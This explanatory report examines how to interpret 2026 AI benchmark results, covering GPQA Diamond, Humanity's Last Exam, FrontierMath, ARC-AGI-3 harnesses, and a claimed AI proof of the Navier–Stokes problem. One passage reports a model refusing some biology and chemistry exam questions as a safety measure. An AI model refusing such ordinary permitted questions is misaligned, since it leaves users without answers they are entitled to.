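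A public sample problem by the mathematician Ken Ono defines two infinite expressions and asks for the smallest prime that meets four conditions. The solver uses that prime to choose a point, works out how a combination of the two expressions behaves near it, and turns the result into a single integer of about seventy digits. Yang-Hui He thinks mathematicians from other fields cannot follow the question. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) explains that it may write and run code as it works. Epoch gives no human score, but it estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours and that the hardest take days.

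### The latest scores, and who ran the tests

Astra's scores come from OpenAI's own launch table, which the software vendor Vellum relays. Outside results come from the testing firms Vals AI and Artificial Analysis (2026), which both evaluated Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and from Yang-Hui He, who reports FrontierMath scores from Epoch's records.

| Exam | GPT-6 Astra, in OpenAI's table | Claude Fable 5.1, in the same table | A Claude Fable model, outside result |
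|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0% | – | 93.2% (Vals AI) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 57.2% with tools | 65.0% with tools | 53% (Artificial Analysis) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | 87.8% | About 90% (He) |

Astra therefore leads on FrontierMath but trails on HLE, the broadest of the three exams, where Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5 also score higher. Newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were in use by November, so these figures may understate what the best systems can do.

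There is little sign that developers inflated their own scores on GPQA Diamond, although they have an obvious motive to do so. Epoch AI compared published scores with those from its own runs for eight models released between 2023 and 2025. For example, OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch measured 84.5%. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

Epoch measured a higher score for Mistral's model (51.3%) than the published one (48.6%). The standard errors were 2 to 3 points, so the comparison could have missed a small exaggeration but not a large one. The comparison predates Astra.

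Outside test scores are also hard to interpret because Claude Fable 5 refuses some biology and chemistry questions as a safety measure. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* explains that the firm passed refused questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the 93.2% on GPQA Diamond combines answers from two models. If refusals count as wrong answers, the score falls to 55.56%, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*. The higher score is a better measure of what Anthropic's models know, but someone using Fable 5 alone would get results closer to the lower one.

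### What 96% on GPQA Diamond establishes

A score of 96% on 198 questions means about 190 right and 8 wrong. If the 198 questions are a sample from a larger stock of similar ones, the model might have scored a little higher or lower on a different sample. The standard error measures the typical size of that difference:

√(0.96 × 0.04 / 198) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points

Two standard errors either side of 96% gives a range of about 93% to 99%.

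Guessing also needs an allowance. Someone who knows nothing will still get a quarter of four-option questions right, so a fairer scale starts at 25%:

(0.96 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) ≈ 0.95, or 95%

This correction barely changes high scores but reduces low ones substantially. GPT-4 scored 39% when the exam came out, or about 19% after the correction.

So neither guessing nor a lucky set of questions can explain Astra's result. If the answer key is sound and Astra had not already seen the questions, it can pick the right answer to more than nine in ten graduate-level questions of this type, in three sciences. This is evidence of breadth, because few people are specialists in all three. The outsiders' score of 34% suggests how a good physicist might do on the biology questions.

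The size of Astra's lead over specialists is much less certain. The specialists' 65% was for all 448 questions, while Astra's 96% is for Diamond alone. Diamond contains only questions that both expert testers got right, so those testers scored 100% on it by construction. New specialists would probably score between 65% and 100% on Diamond, so comparing 96% with 65% makes the lead look larger than anyone has shown it to be.

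### Wrong answer keys

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked HLE's chemistry and biology answers. It found published evidence that directly contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only questions, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

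FutureHouse blamed the errors on how the organizers chose questions, a method that could raise the share of faulty questions even if everyone was careful. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong official answer, and current models can solve 80% of the other 950. If the organizers reject every question on which the models match the official answer, they remove 760 sound questions and keep 190. Nearly all of the 50 faulty questions remain, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% to about 21%.

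Phan and colleagues responded with their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health, and with 15.4% across the whole exam. The team said the 18% would rise to 25% if one dissenting reviewer were enough to flag a question, which means the rule for counting errors explains much of the gap between the two audits. Experts can also disagree with a correct answer. But if 15% of the official answers are wrong, a scientist who knew everything would score only about 85%, and Fable 5.1's 65% would be about three-quarters of that.

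FrontierMath had a similar problem. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. On 12 June, Epoch released a second version that addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. In Tier 4 alone, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven.

The errors in FrontierMath do not discredit the models' high scores. Correcting them raised scores and left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The faulty problems had understated the models' ability, because correct solutions to them got no marks. AI also helped to find mistakes that expert mathematicians had missed, which counts in the models' favour.

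### Contamination, and the case for private questions

When test questions or close copies of them leak into training data (contamination), a model may reproduce a memorized answer to a question it could not have solved. GPQA and most of HLE are public, so outsiders cannot easily rule out contamination.

The consultancy Noze points out that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The drop could mean that Astra had memorized published vulnerabilities or that the new tasks were harder, and the scores alone can't show which.

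Defenders of the scores reply that private, newly written questions avoid the problem. *Thinking Machines* (2025) describes leaks from FrontierMath as nearly impossible, since over 70 mathematicians wrote original problems for it under strict data protection. However, OpenAI paid for FrontierMath's development and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, in 2025 OpenAI held 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions, while Epoch withheld the other 20.

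Results on the problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI suggest that leaked answers do not explain OpenAI's scores. In 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 withheld problems. That is a quarter of the withheld problems, compared with about a ninth of those OpenAI had. Leaked answers should have produced the opposite pattern, although the numbers are small.

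The same reasoning is more persuasive for Astra. Epoch has since removed only seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-back problems should still be in the exam. Two of the 43 current problems are public, which leaves 41 for scoring, and Astra's 97.6% corresponds to solving 40 of them. If Epoch has not shared the held-back problems since, Astra must have solved at least 12 of them without OpenAI having the answers.

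The reply therefore rebuts the charge that Astra had memorized the FrontierMath answers, but it doesn't defend GPQA scores against the same charge. It also doesn't show that a model would do as well on other kinds of mathematics, because a developer can train a model on many new problems in the exam's style without leaking any from the exam itself. Keeping an exam private also means that fewer people can check it, which may be one reason why FrontierMath's errors went uncorrected for about a year and a half.

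### Tools and small question sets

Yang-Hui He recalls that three years ago, a chatbot would more or less guess when asked for the seventh digit of 23/145. Today a model passes the calculation to a program. Scientists use computers too, so using tools doesn't invalidate a score, but the score then measures the model and its tools together and should not be compared with one earned without tools. Fable 5 scored 63.8% on HLE with tools in OpenAI's table and 53% in the Artificial Analysis run. It would be premature to treat this gap as a disagreement about the model without checking the tools, refusals and settings in each test.

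Web search is another problem on a public exam, because the model might find the question itself online. Epoch could allow search in its 2025 FrontierMath tests because the problems were not public.

Tools also make it easier to get a correct answer without a sound argument. A model can compute many cases, find a pattern and submit the number that fits, for full marks. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) gives this as a reason to doubt that such exams measure mathematical reasoning, and cites earlier work in which models often reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. FrontierMath's long answers prevent blind guessing, but a model can still get them right by testing a pattern thoroughly without proving it.

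With only 41 scored problems, each one is worth 2.4 points, so Astra's lead of almost ten points over Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 is a difference of four problems. Results can also vary between runs of the same model. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. In January 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded that a grading fault on one problem had caused correct answers from GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 to be marked wrong. A result of 40 out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate from about 87% to nearly 100%. Even the low end of that range is very high, but the range is too wide to rank the leading models with confidence.

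### Saturation

An exam is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between systems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (May 2026) calls GPQA "clearly saturated", and Vals AI now lists it as archived. On Astra's launch page, OpenAI says FrontierMath Tier 4 is saturated too. Scores on Tier 4 rose from near zero in April 2025 to about 90% in the summer of 2026.

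A saturated exam cannot show how far a model's ability extends beyond it, or whether the model has weaknesses that the exam did not test. Epoch's article argues that the old exams share four features: they use only text, they are easy to grade, each task takes a person hours at most, and human experts can do the tasks. Changing any of these can expose new weaknesses. For example, Epoch's staff laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, gave models the instruction manual and asked in which step each part first appeared. The best models in spring 2026 scored around 40%. In informal trials, people finished the task in well under half an hour.

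### What a closed question leaves out

Yang-Hui He concludes from FrontierMath that AI can now solve the typical research problem in any branch of mathematics 90% of the time without human help, "so long as it is well defined". That condition narrows the claim considerably. The Tier 4 problems each have one exact answer that a computer can check, but much of mathematics consists of proofs, which do not fit that format. By the autumn, AI had solved ten of the 49 open problems in a separate Epoch collection, half of them together with humans.

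Before the model begins the GPQA question about quantum states, the examiner has already decided that the energy difference is what matters, supplied exact lifetimes and guaranteed that one of four answers is correct. A physicist in a laboratory would first have to suspect that there were two states and decide whether the matter was worth months of work. She would then have to design a measurement that could prove her wrong. If the data showed one broad bump instead of the two narrow ones she expected, she would need to judge whether the cause was a single state, a faulty detector or too few readings. She would also have to decide when to stop, without a list of possible answers to choose from.

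"Humanity's Last Exam" (Phan et al.) acknowledges that a high score "would not alone suggest" autonomous research ability or AGI. Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, two of Phan's co-authors, have since made bolder statements.

Models have so far done less well on work without an answer key. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None met the standard it expects of an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. Only one organization supplied the tasks and judged the quality of the work, but the models were newer than those with the exam scores above.

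An advocate can fairly answer that scientists spend much of their time on well-defined pieces of larger problems, so a system that reliably solves those pieces could already do much of their work. The exam scores support that claim, at least for pieces that resemble the exam questions. Someone still has to divide the larger problem into pieces and notice when it has been divided wrongly.

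## Reading scores on unfamiliar puzzles: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests some of what the science exams leave out. It consists of short video games without instructions, so a system has to work out for itself what the problem is. When the test launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that supplies a model's prompts, tools and memory. According to Information Age, Brockman posted that day that the test was "now saturated". The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, declined to call Astra AGI.

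### Intelligence as efficient learning

The test grew out of *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, who later co-founded ARC Prize. Chollet distinguishes intelligence from skill, which is how well a system does a task. He defines intelligence as how efficiently the system acquires skill across a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from those it has met before.

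Suppose two people with the same prior knowledge reach the same standard at chess, one after 50 games and the other after 5,000. Chollet would call the first more intelligent, though both are equally skilled. Developers can make a system skilled at a task by training it on enough examples, so in his view a high score on a familiar task is weak evidence of intelligence. A test has to control for what the system already knew and how much it had practised.

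Every test requires some prior knowledge, so ARC Prize tries to use only what nearly everyone has, such as the ideas that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals. It leaves out words, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green for "go".

*On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 reply to Chollet, doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it. Aguilera Briones warns that the ARC tests may measure only aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

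The first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, used still images. The solver saw a few pairs of coloured grids, inferred the rule that turned one grid into the other, and applied it to a new grid. Models eventually did very well on both, but ARC Prize suspects that some had already been trained on puzzles of this kind. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a run in which Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own numbering of the colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the numbering. As with FrontierMath, a developer could gain an advantage without seeing the secret puzzles, by training a model on millions of similar ones. For the third version, ARC Prize therefore kept 110 of the 135 games private and designed them to be harder than the 25 public games and different from them.

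### Playing a game without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, which a model receives as text. The player can use some combination of five keys, an undo and a click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The model is told which actions are available but not what they do, and its prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

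One of the public games, tu93, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A newcomer might go about it like this:

1. Press a key and see what changes on the grid.
2. Guess a rule, for example that one block is the player and that touching a guard is fatal.
3. Predict what the next move will do, make the move, and revise the rule if the prediction fails.
4. Guess the goal, since the game gives no description of it and confirms a correct guess only by ending the level.
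5. Plan a route to the goal and follow it in as few moves as possible.

The opening level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Astra also built on what it had learned when it played tu93 in a harness that let it write and run code. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra first wrote a program to navigate the maze, then added combat rules and a model of the patrols. It also wrote a program that compared its predictions with what happened on the grid.

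Experimental science relies heavily on proposing hidden mechanisms, intervening to test them, and revising them when predictions fail. In ARC-AGI-3, unlike in GPQA, the player must also choose each experiment.

The games differ from scientific research in several ways. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, while laboratory instruments give noisy readings and may be faulty. ARC Prize has also confirmed that each game has a solution, which people can usually find in minutes. Scientists have no such guarantee and may be asking the wrong question. The games also deliberately exclude the specialist knowledge that scientists spend years building and rely on in their work. A high score is therefore evidence about one part of scientific reasoning, the cycle of guessing and testing, under unusually favourable conditions.

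### How the scoring works

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that a system completes, the basic formula is:

level score = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the system used. If people need 20 actions and the system takes 40, it scores (20/40)² = 0.25, or 25%. Without the square it would score 50%, which ARC Prize considered too generous for using twice as many actions. An unfinished level scores zero. ARC Prize planned to stop a system once it had used five times as many actions as the median human, at which point finishing the level would score 4%.

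A system that beats the human baseline can earn up to 115% on a level, which lets it make up for slow play on another level. The score for a whole game cannot exceed 100%. The printed formula would instead allow 132% on a level, because it applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring.

Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Suppose a system matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game, takes 40 actions instead of 20 on the fourth, and never finishes the other two. Its score for the game is:

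(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6) = 7/21, or about 33%

The system completed two-thirds of the levels but earned only a third of the marks. Astra's 62.7% is also an average of efficiency scores, not the share of games it finished.

The formula counts only actions in the game, and a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing marks. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that restarting a level also counts as an action, so a mistake that forces a restart lowers the score.

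### Results from March to September 2026

The scores below are for the private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, run through its standard harness.

| Model | Score | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | At launch |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | By July |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | By July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | July |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | July |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | September |

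The two small scores between the launch and GPT-5.6 Sol come from Alberto's newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Alberto also predicted that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. Scores rose slowly until the summer and then very fast. ARC Prize's analysts attributed Opus 5's jump to better logical reasoning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

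The Decoder also suggests that developers may have trained for this kind of game, since Opus 5 was the first Claude model that Anthropic developed after the format became public. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of interactive puzzles, and found a much smaller improvement over Opus 4.8 than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. One would expect this pattern if Opus 5 had been trained on similar games, but Ning's results cannot show what Anthropic used in training.

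The same doubt applies to Astra, which came out even later. The doubt is serious under Chollet's own definition, because the score counts a system's moves in the game but not its earlier practice. ARC Prize can keep the games secret and make them unusual, but it cannot see how many similar games a developer's model has already played.

### What the adapter preserves

ARC Prize published two sets of results for Astra, each from a different harness. Its standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and passes along only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses two memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models.

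OpenAI had argued for those features in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders explain that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes on them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

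The first feature, retained reasoning, carries the model's hidden reasoning, which ARC Prize cannot read, from one request to the next. The second, compaction, replaces the older part of a long conversation with a summary instead of deleting it. With both features, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Neither feature gives the model any information about how the games work.

Astra gained even more from the adapter. On the standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% at the low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including "none". At that setting there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so the better record of the game may have helped at least as much as preserving the reasoning. ARC Prize's comparison changes both features at once, so it cannot separate their effects.

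### Which of Astra's scores counts?

The argument for using the 99.9% score is that it measures the product people use. OpenAI runs ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex with both features switched on, and any developer can use these features. Human testers also remember why they made their last move. Making Astra rely on its notes alone therefore tests its note-taking as well as its ability to learn a game.

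The argument for using Astra's 62.7% is that it can be compared with other models' scores. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that after the launch many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase. Other companies' models may also gain from a different harness. The Next Web reports that Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

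ARC Prize originally excluded harnesses from its official scores because a good one can contain its builders' insight. Its early tests included a harness from Duke University, developed using a few public games. On a variant of one game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

Chollet later said, in reply to OpenAI's July results, that harnesses built for the benchmark remain off limits but general settings available to every customer are "fair game". He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but accepted this as long as testers report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

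This seems a reasonable place to draw the line. The adapter contains no game-specific strategy, so its result is good evidence of what Astra can do with a working memory. The standard score is the right one for ranking Astra against other companies' models. Astra also outscored Sol, another OpenAI model, when both had the memory features on. Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private games, while Sol scored 38.3% on the public ones. Sol's score comes from OpenAI's own test.

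### How people do on the same games

ARC Prize often says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that each game can be finished by someone, but an ordinary person would not score 100%. ARC Prize paid members of the public to try the games at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people trying each game, and kept only the games that at least two of them finished.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which total 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of fourteen finished one of the hardest. Some of those who didn't finish probably gave up, since half of all unsuccessful attempts in the wider study lasted less than six minutes.

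OpenAI used the logs of those games to estimate that the average tester would score 48%. A low human score makes OpenAI's models look better, but the estimate is plausible given the completion rate of 42%. The estimate also suggests that Alberto was wrong to write that humans "reliably" score above 90%. If it is right, Astra beat the average tester even with the standard harness and on harder games.

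The baseline in ARC Prize's formula is more demanding. For each level, it is the median number of actions among only the people who completed that level. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

The forum commenter momom2 called the original contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen their measure to produce a striking result. The complaint is partly fair, because the human figure is the share of games that at least two people finished, while the AI figure is an average efficiency score. But on the same measure, the scores at launch were roughly 48% for humans and 0.5% for AI, so the gap was real.

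Measuring efficiency by the number of actions also ignores cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### If a perfect score is not proof, what is the test for?

On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize called the result "meaningful progress towards generalization" but said, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". It said it had made clear when the test launched that saturating it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking.

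This can look evasive, because ARC Prize had used low scores as evidence that AGI was absent. In its report on human performance, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." It also advertised the test, on an early version of the *ARC-AGI-3* web page, as the first to measure "human-like intelligence in AI". If failing the test showed that a system was not AGI, one might expect passing it to show that a system was.

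ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that cannot learn a simple game fails that definition. One that learns 55 games has shown that it can efficiently learn 55 similar skills, but it might still be slow to learn from a noisy experiment or an ambiguous conversation, so passing the test would not establish that it is AGI. Toby Walsh made much the same point to Information Age, describing what the test measures as "a very specific part of AGI".

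ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard harness, where Astra falls well short. This is a weaker reason to withhold the AGI label, since people keep their memories as they play. The advertising was harder to justify, because a test doesn't measure human-like intelligence as a whole if it can rule out AGI but not confirm it.

Passing should still change some minds, because the low scores from March can't be used as evidence against AGI anymore and ARC Prize's prediction about efficiency proved wrong. ARC Prize plans to keep making new tests for whatever gap remains, and is considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation and AI systems that improve themselves. Most people could not pass a demanding test of either, so a model's failure on one would no longer show that it falls short of an ordinary person.

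## Checking claims of mathematical discovery

Exam questions come with an answer key, and every ARC-AGI-3 game has a solution that its designers know. An open problem has neither. When a company announces that its AI has solved one, readers have to judge the claim in other ways, and seven questions cover most of what can go wrong:

1. Is the proof correct?
2. Does it prove the problem as stated, or an easier relative?
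3. Is it new?
4. Which AI system produced it?
5. What did people contribute?
6. What did it cost?
7. How many attempts did it take, counting the problems that the system failed to solve?

A result adds to mathematics if it is correct and new. The questions about systems, human help, cost and attempts matter more for judging whether AGI has arrived, because a proof can be correct and new even if people did most of the thinking or the AI failed at everything else it tried. All seven questions apply to OpenAI's announcement of 8 September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move.

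### What a Lean check guarantees

OpenAI released its proof as a written manuscript and as code in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Lean code sets out the definitions and the theorem, then the proof. A small program at Lean's core accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed logical rules, from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or on how elegant it is. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, described the computer as "way pickier than I am", according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

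A proof that passes Lean's check shows that the theorem follows from the definitions exactly as the author typed them. Lean's core program could have a bug, but running several independently written checkers makes that an unlikely source of error. An author could also hide an unproved assumption, but Lean can list every axiom a proof relies on, so others can find it.

The typed theorem is a more likely place for a mistake. Lean's main library, Mathlib, assigns every function a derivative at every point, and uses zero wherever no real derivative exists. The convention is convenient, but a careless definition of a fluid flow could then admit a jagged flow that satisfies the equations only because of those artificial zeros. Lean would accept the proof, and the theorem would be worthless. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard gave the same warning about the Riemann proof, saying that one must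 make sure a Lean verification is "proving the thing that you want it to be proving", in a press report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

A proof can pass every check and still not prove the Riemann hypothesis if the typed statement misstates the hypothesis. Understanding AI overlooked this risk when it wrote that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once. The experts who certified the proof, from the organization that develops Lean and the group that supports Mathlib, examined both the typed statement and the proof and declared both correct. A physics graduate student kept claiming that the code did not prove the hypothesis, and her posts reached a large audience, but Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* that the experts still accept the proof.

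A Lean check also doesn't cover the written proof that people read. When an AI translates a written argument into Lean, it may fill a gap or take a different route, so the Lean version can be sound even if the written one is not. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) cites a paper about this problem, Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026). Lean also cannot check whether a result is new, who thought of it, or whether anybody will learn something from it.

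### What OpenAI proved

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Engineers use them to design aircraft, and forecasters use them to predict the weather. Since the 1930s mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can reach unlimited speed within a finite time, an event called a singularity or blow-up. Viscosity, the fluid's internal friction, tends to prevent this by evening out the motion. No real fluid moves infinitely fast, so a blow-up would mean that the equations had stopped describing the fluid.

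OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a suitably chosen smooth outside force, one without jumps or spikes, can make a fluid at rest form a vortex. The vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand, speeding up as it shrinks. Its speed grows without limit as a definite moment approaches, although the fluid's total energy remains finite.

Whether this solves the prize problem depends on the official wording. *Existence and Smoothness of the Navier–Stokes Equation* (Fefferman, 2022) sets out four statements for the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of them.

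| Statement | Setting | Outside force | What a solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All of space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| B | A pattern that repeats in space | None | Every smooth starting flow stays smooth forever |
| C | All of space | Smooth force allowed | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |
| D | A pattern that repeats in space | Smooth force allowed | For some starting flow and force, no smooth solution lasts forever |

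OpenAI claims C and D. Both belong to the official problem, so a correct proof of either settles it. But A and C could both be true, because a fluid might stay smooth whenever it is left alone and still break down when stirred in just the right way. OpenAI's result therefore leaves open whether an undisturbed fluid can break down.

One might suspect that the force makes the problem easy. The equations can be rearranged to give the force:

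f = ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

Here f is the force, u is the fluid's velocity, p is its pressure and ν is its viscosity. The terms on the right stand for the change in velocity over time, the momentum carried by the flow, the push from pressure differences, and friction. Anyone can write down an incompressible flow whose speed becomes infinite, substitute it into the right side and calculate the force that would produce it. Normally that force also becomes infinite, so the exercise proves nothing.

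Clay's conditions rule this trick out by requiring the force to stay smooth at all times, including the moment of blow-up, and to fade at great distances. The terms on the right must each grow without limit and yet cancel almost perfectly, as 1,000,000 and −999,999 leave only 1. Finding a flow with that balance is the hard part, and OpenAI says its system found one. Fefferman included the option of a force because he wanted to give solvers "reasonable leeway" while keeping what he considered the heart of the problem, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI exploited a loophole by using the forced version.

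The official text also shows how easily a formal statement can omit a condition. It did not originally state that in the repeating version the pressure must repeat too, and a later correction added this. Anyone who typed the original conditions into Lean would have checked a slightly different problem.

The unforced question may soon be settled. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, posted a 79-page paper that claims a blow-up with no outside force. According to Hindustan Times, they had not yet released a numerical data file needed to check a key step. If their claim holds, their result will be stronger than OpenAI's.

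### Has anyone outside OpenAI confirmed the proof?

On the day of the announcement, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result, but still wrote "if the result holds up to further scrutiny". Three days later, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called the institute's review process "deliberately unhurried". Clay's rules require a solution to have been published in a qualifying publication for at least two years and to be generally accepted by mathematicians, so it cannot award a prize before September 2028. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim one.

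Clay had not changed its position by 4 December. Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) still referred to "claims" that the problem was settled, and said its rules require both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, which relays a BBC report, adds that people have not yet verified the Navier–Stokes solution as confidently as the Riemann proof.

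Other mathematicians have begun to work through the ideas. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026), from September, cites particular sections and appendices of OpenAI's 166-page manuscript. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), from November, adds rapidly oscillating pulses to correct the remaining error. These papers help people understand how a forced blow-up is possible, but they are not a page-by-page check of OpenAI's argument.

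The proof is very probably correct, given that it passed the Lean check. The main remaining doubt is whether the statement in Lean matches the Clay Mathematics Institute's statement of the problem, which specialists can check in far less time than they would need to understand the proof.

### Whose idea was it?

Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, developed the approach over several years for related equations, though the forces they used were not fully smooth. Alpöge and Buckmaster extended it to smooth forces, with a great deal of help from AI, and released their results the night before OpenAI's announcement. Their main result concerned the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity.

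Tao (2026) called this "a remarkable achievement" and explained the strategy. One starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, tightly localized ripple. The larger, slower motion amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates the flow just before the blow-up. Then one adds a finer ripple for the new motion to amplify, and so on.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows a similar method, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. How this came about is in dispute.

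Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had a breakthrough on 15 August, as Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, recounts. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI heard of their progress in early September and then adopted their method. The pair had put all their drafts into Codex. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions and did not get an answer. He also says that OpenAI proposed he write up the Navier–Stokes result alone, without Alpöge, who works for its rival Anthropic. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, disputes having asked for Alpöge's name to be removed, according to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*

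OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort. It says it heard on 1 September that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, set its new model to work on all the open ones, and learned only afterwards what Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved. It denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work before publication, and it acknowledges that they obtained the forced Euler result first. At first OpenAI said it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Later it said an internal investigation had established that Buckmaster's prompts "could not have influenced the system in any way".

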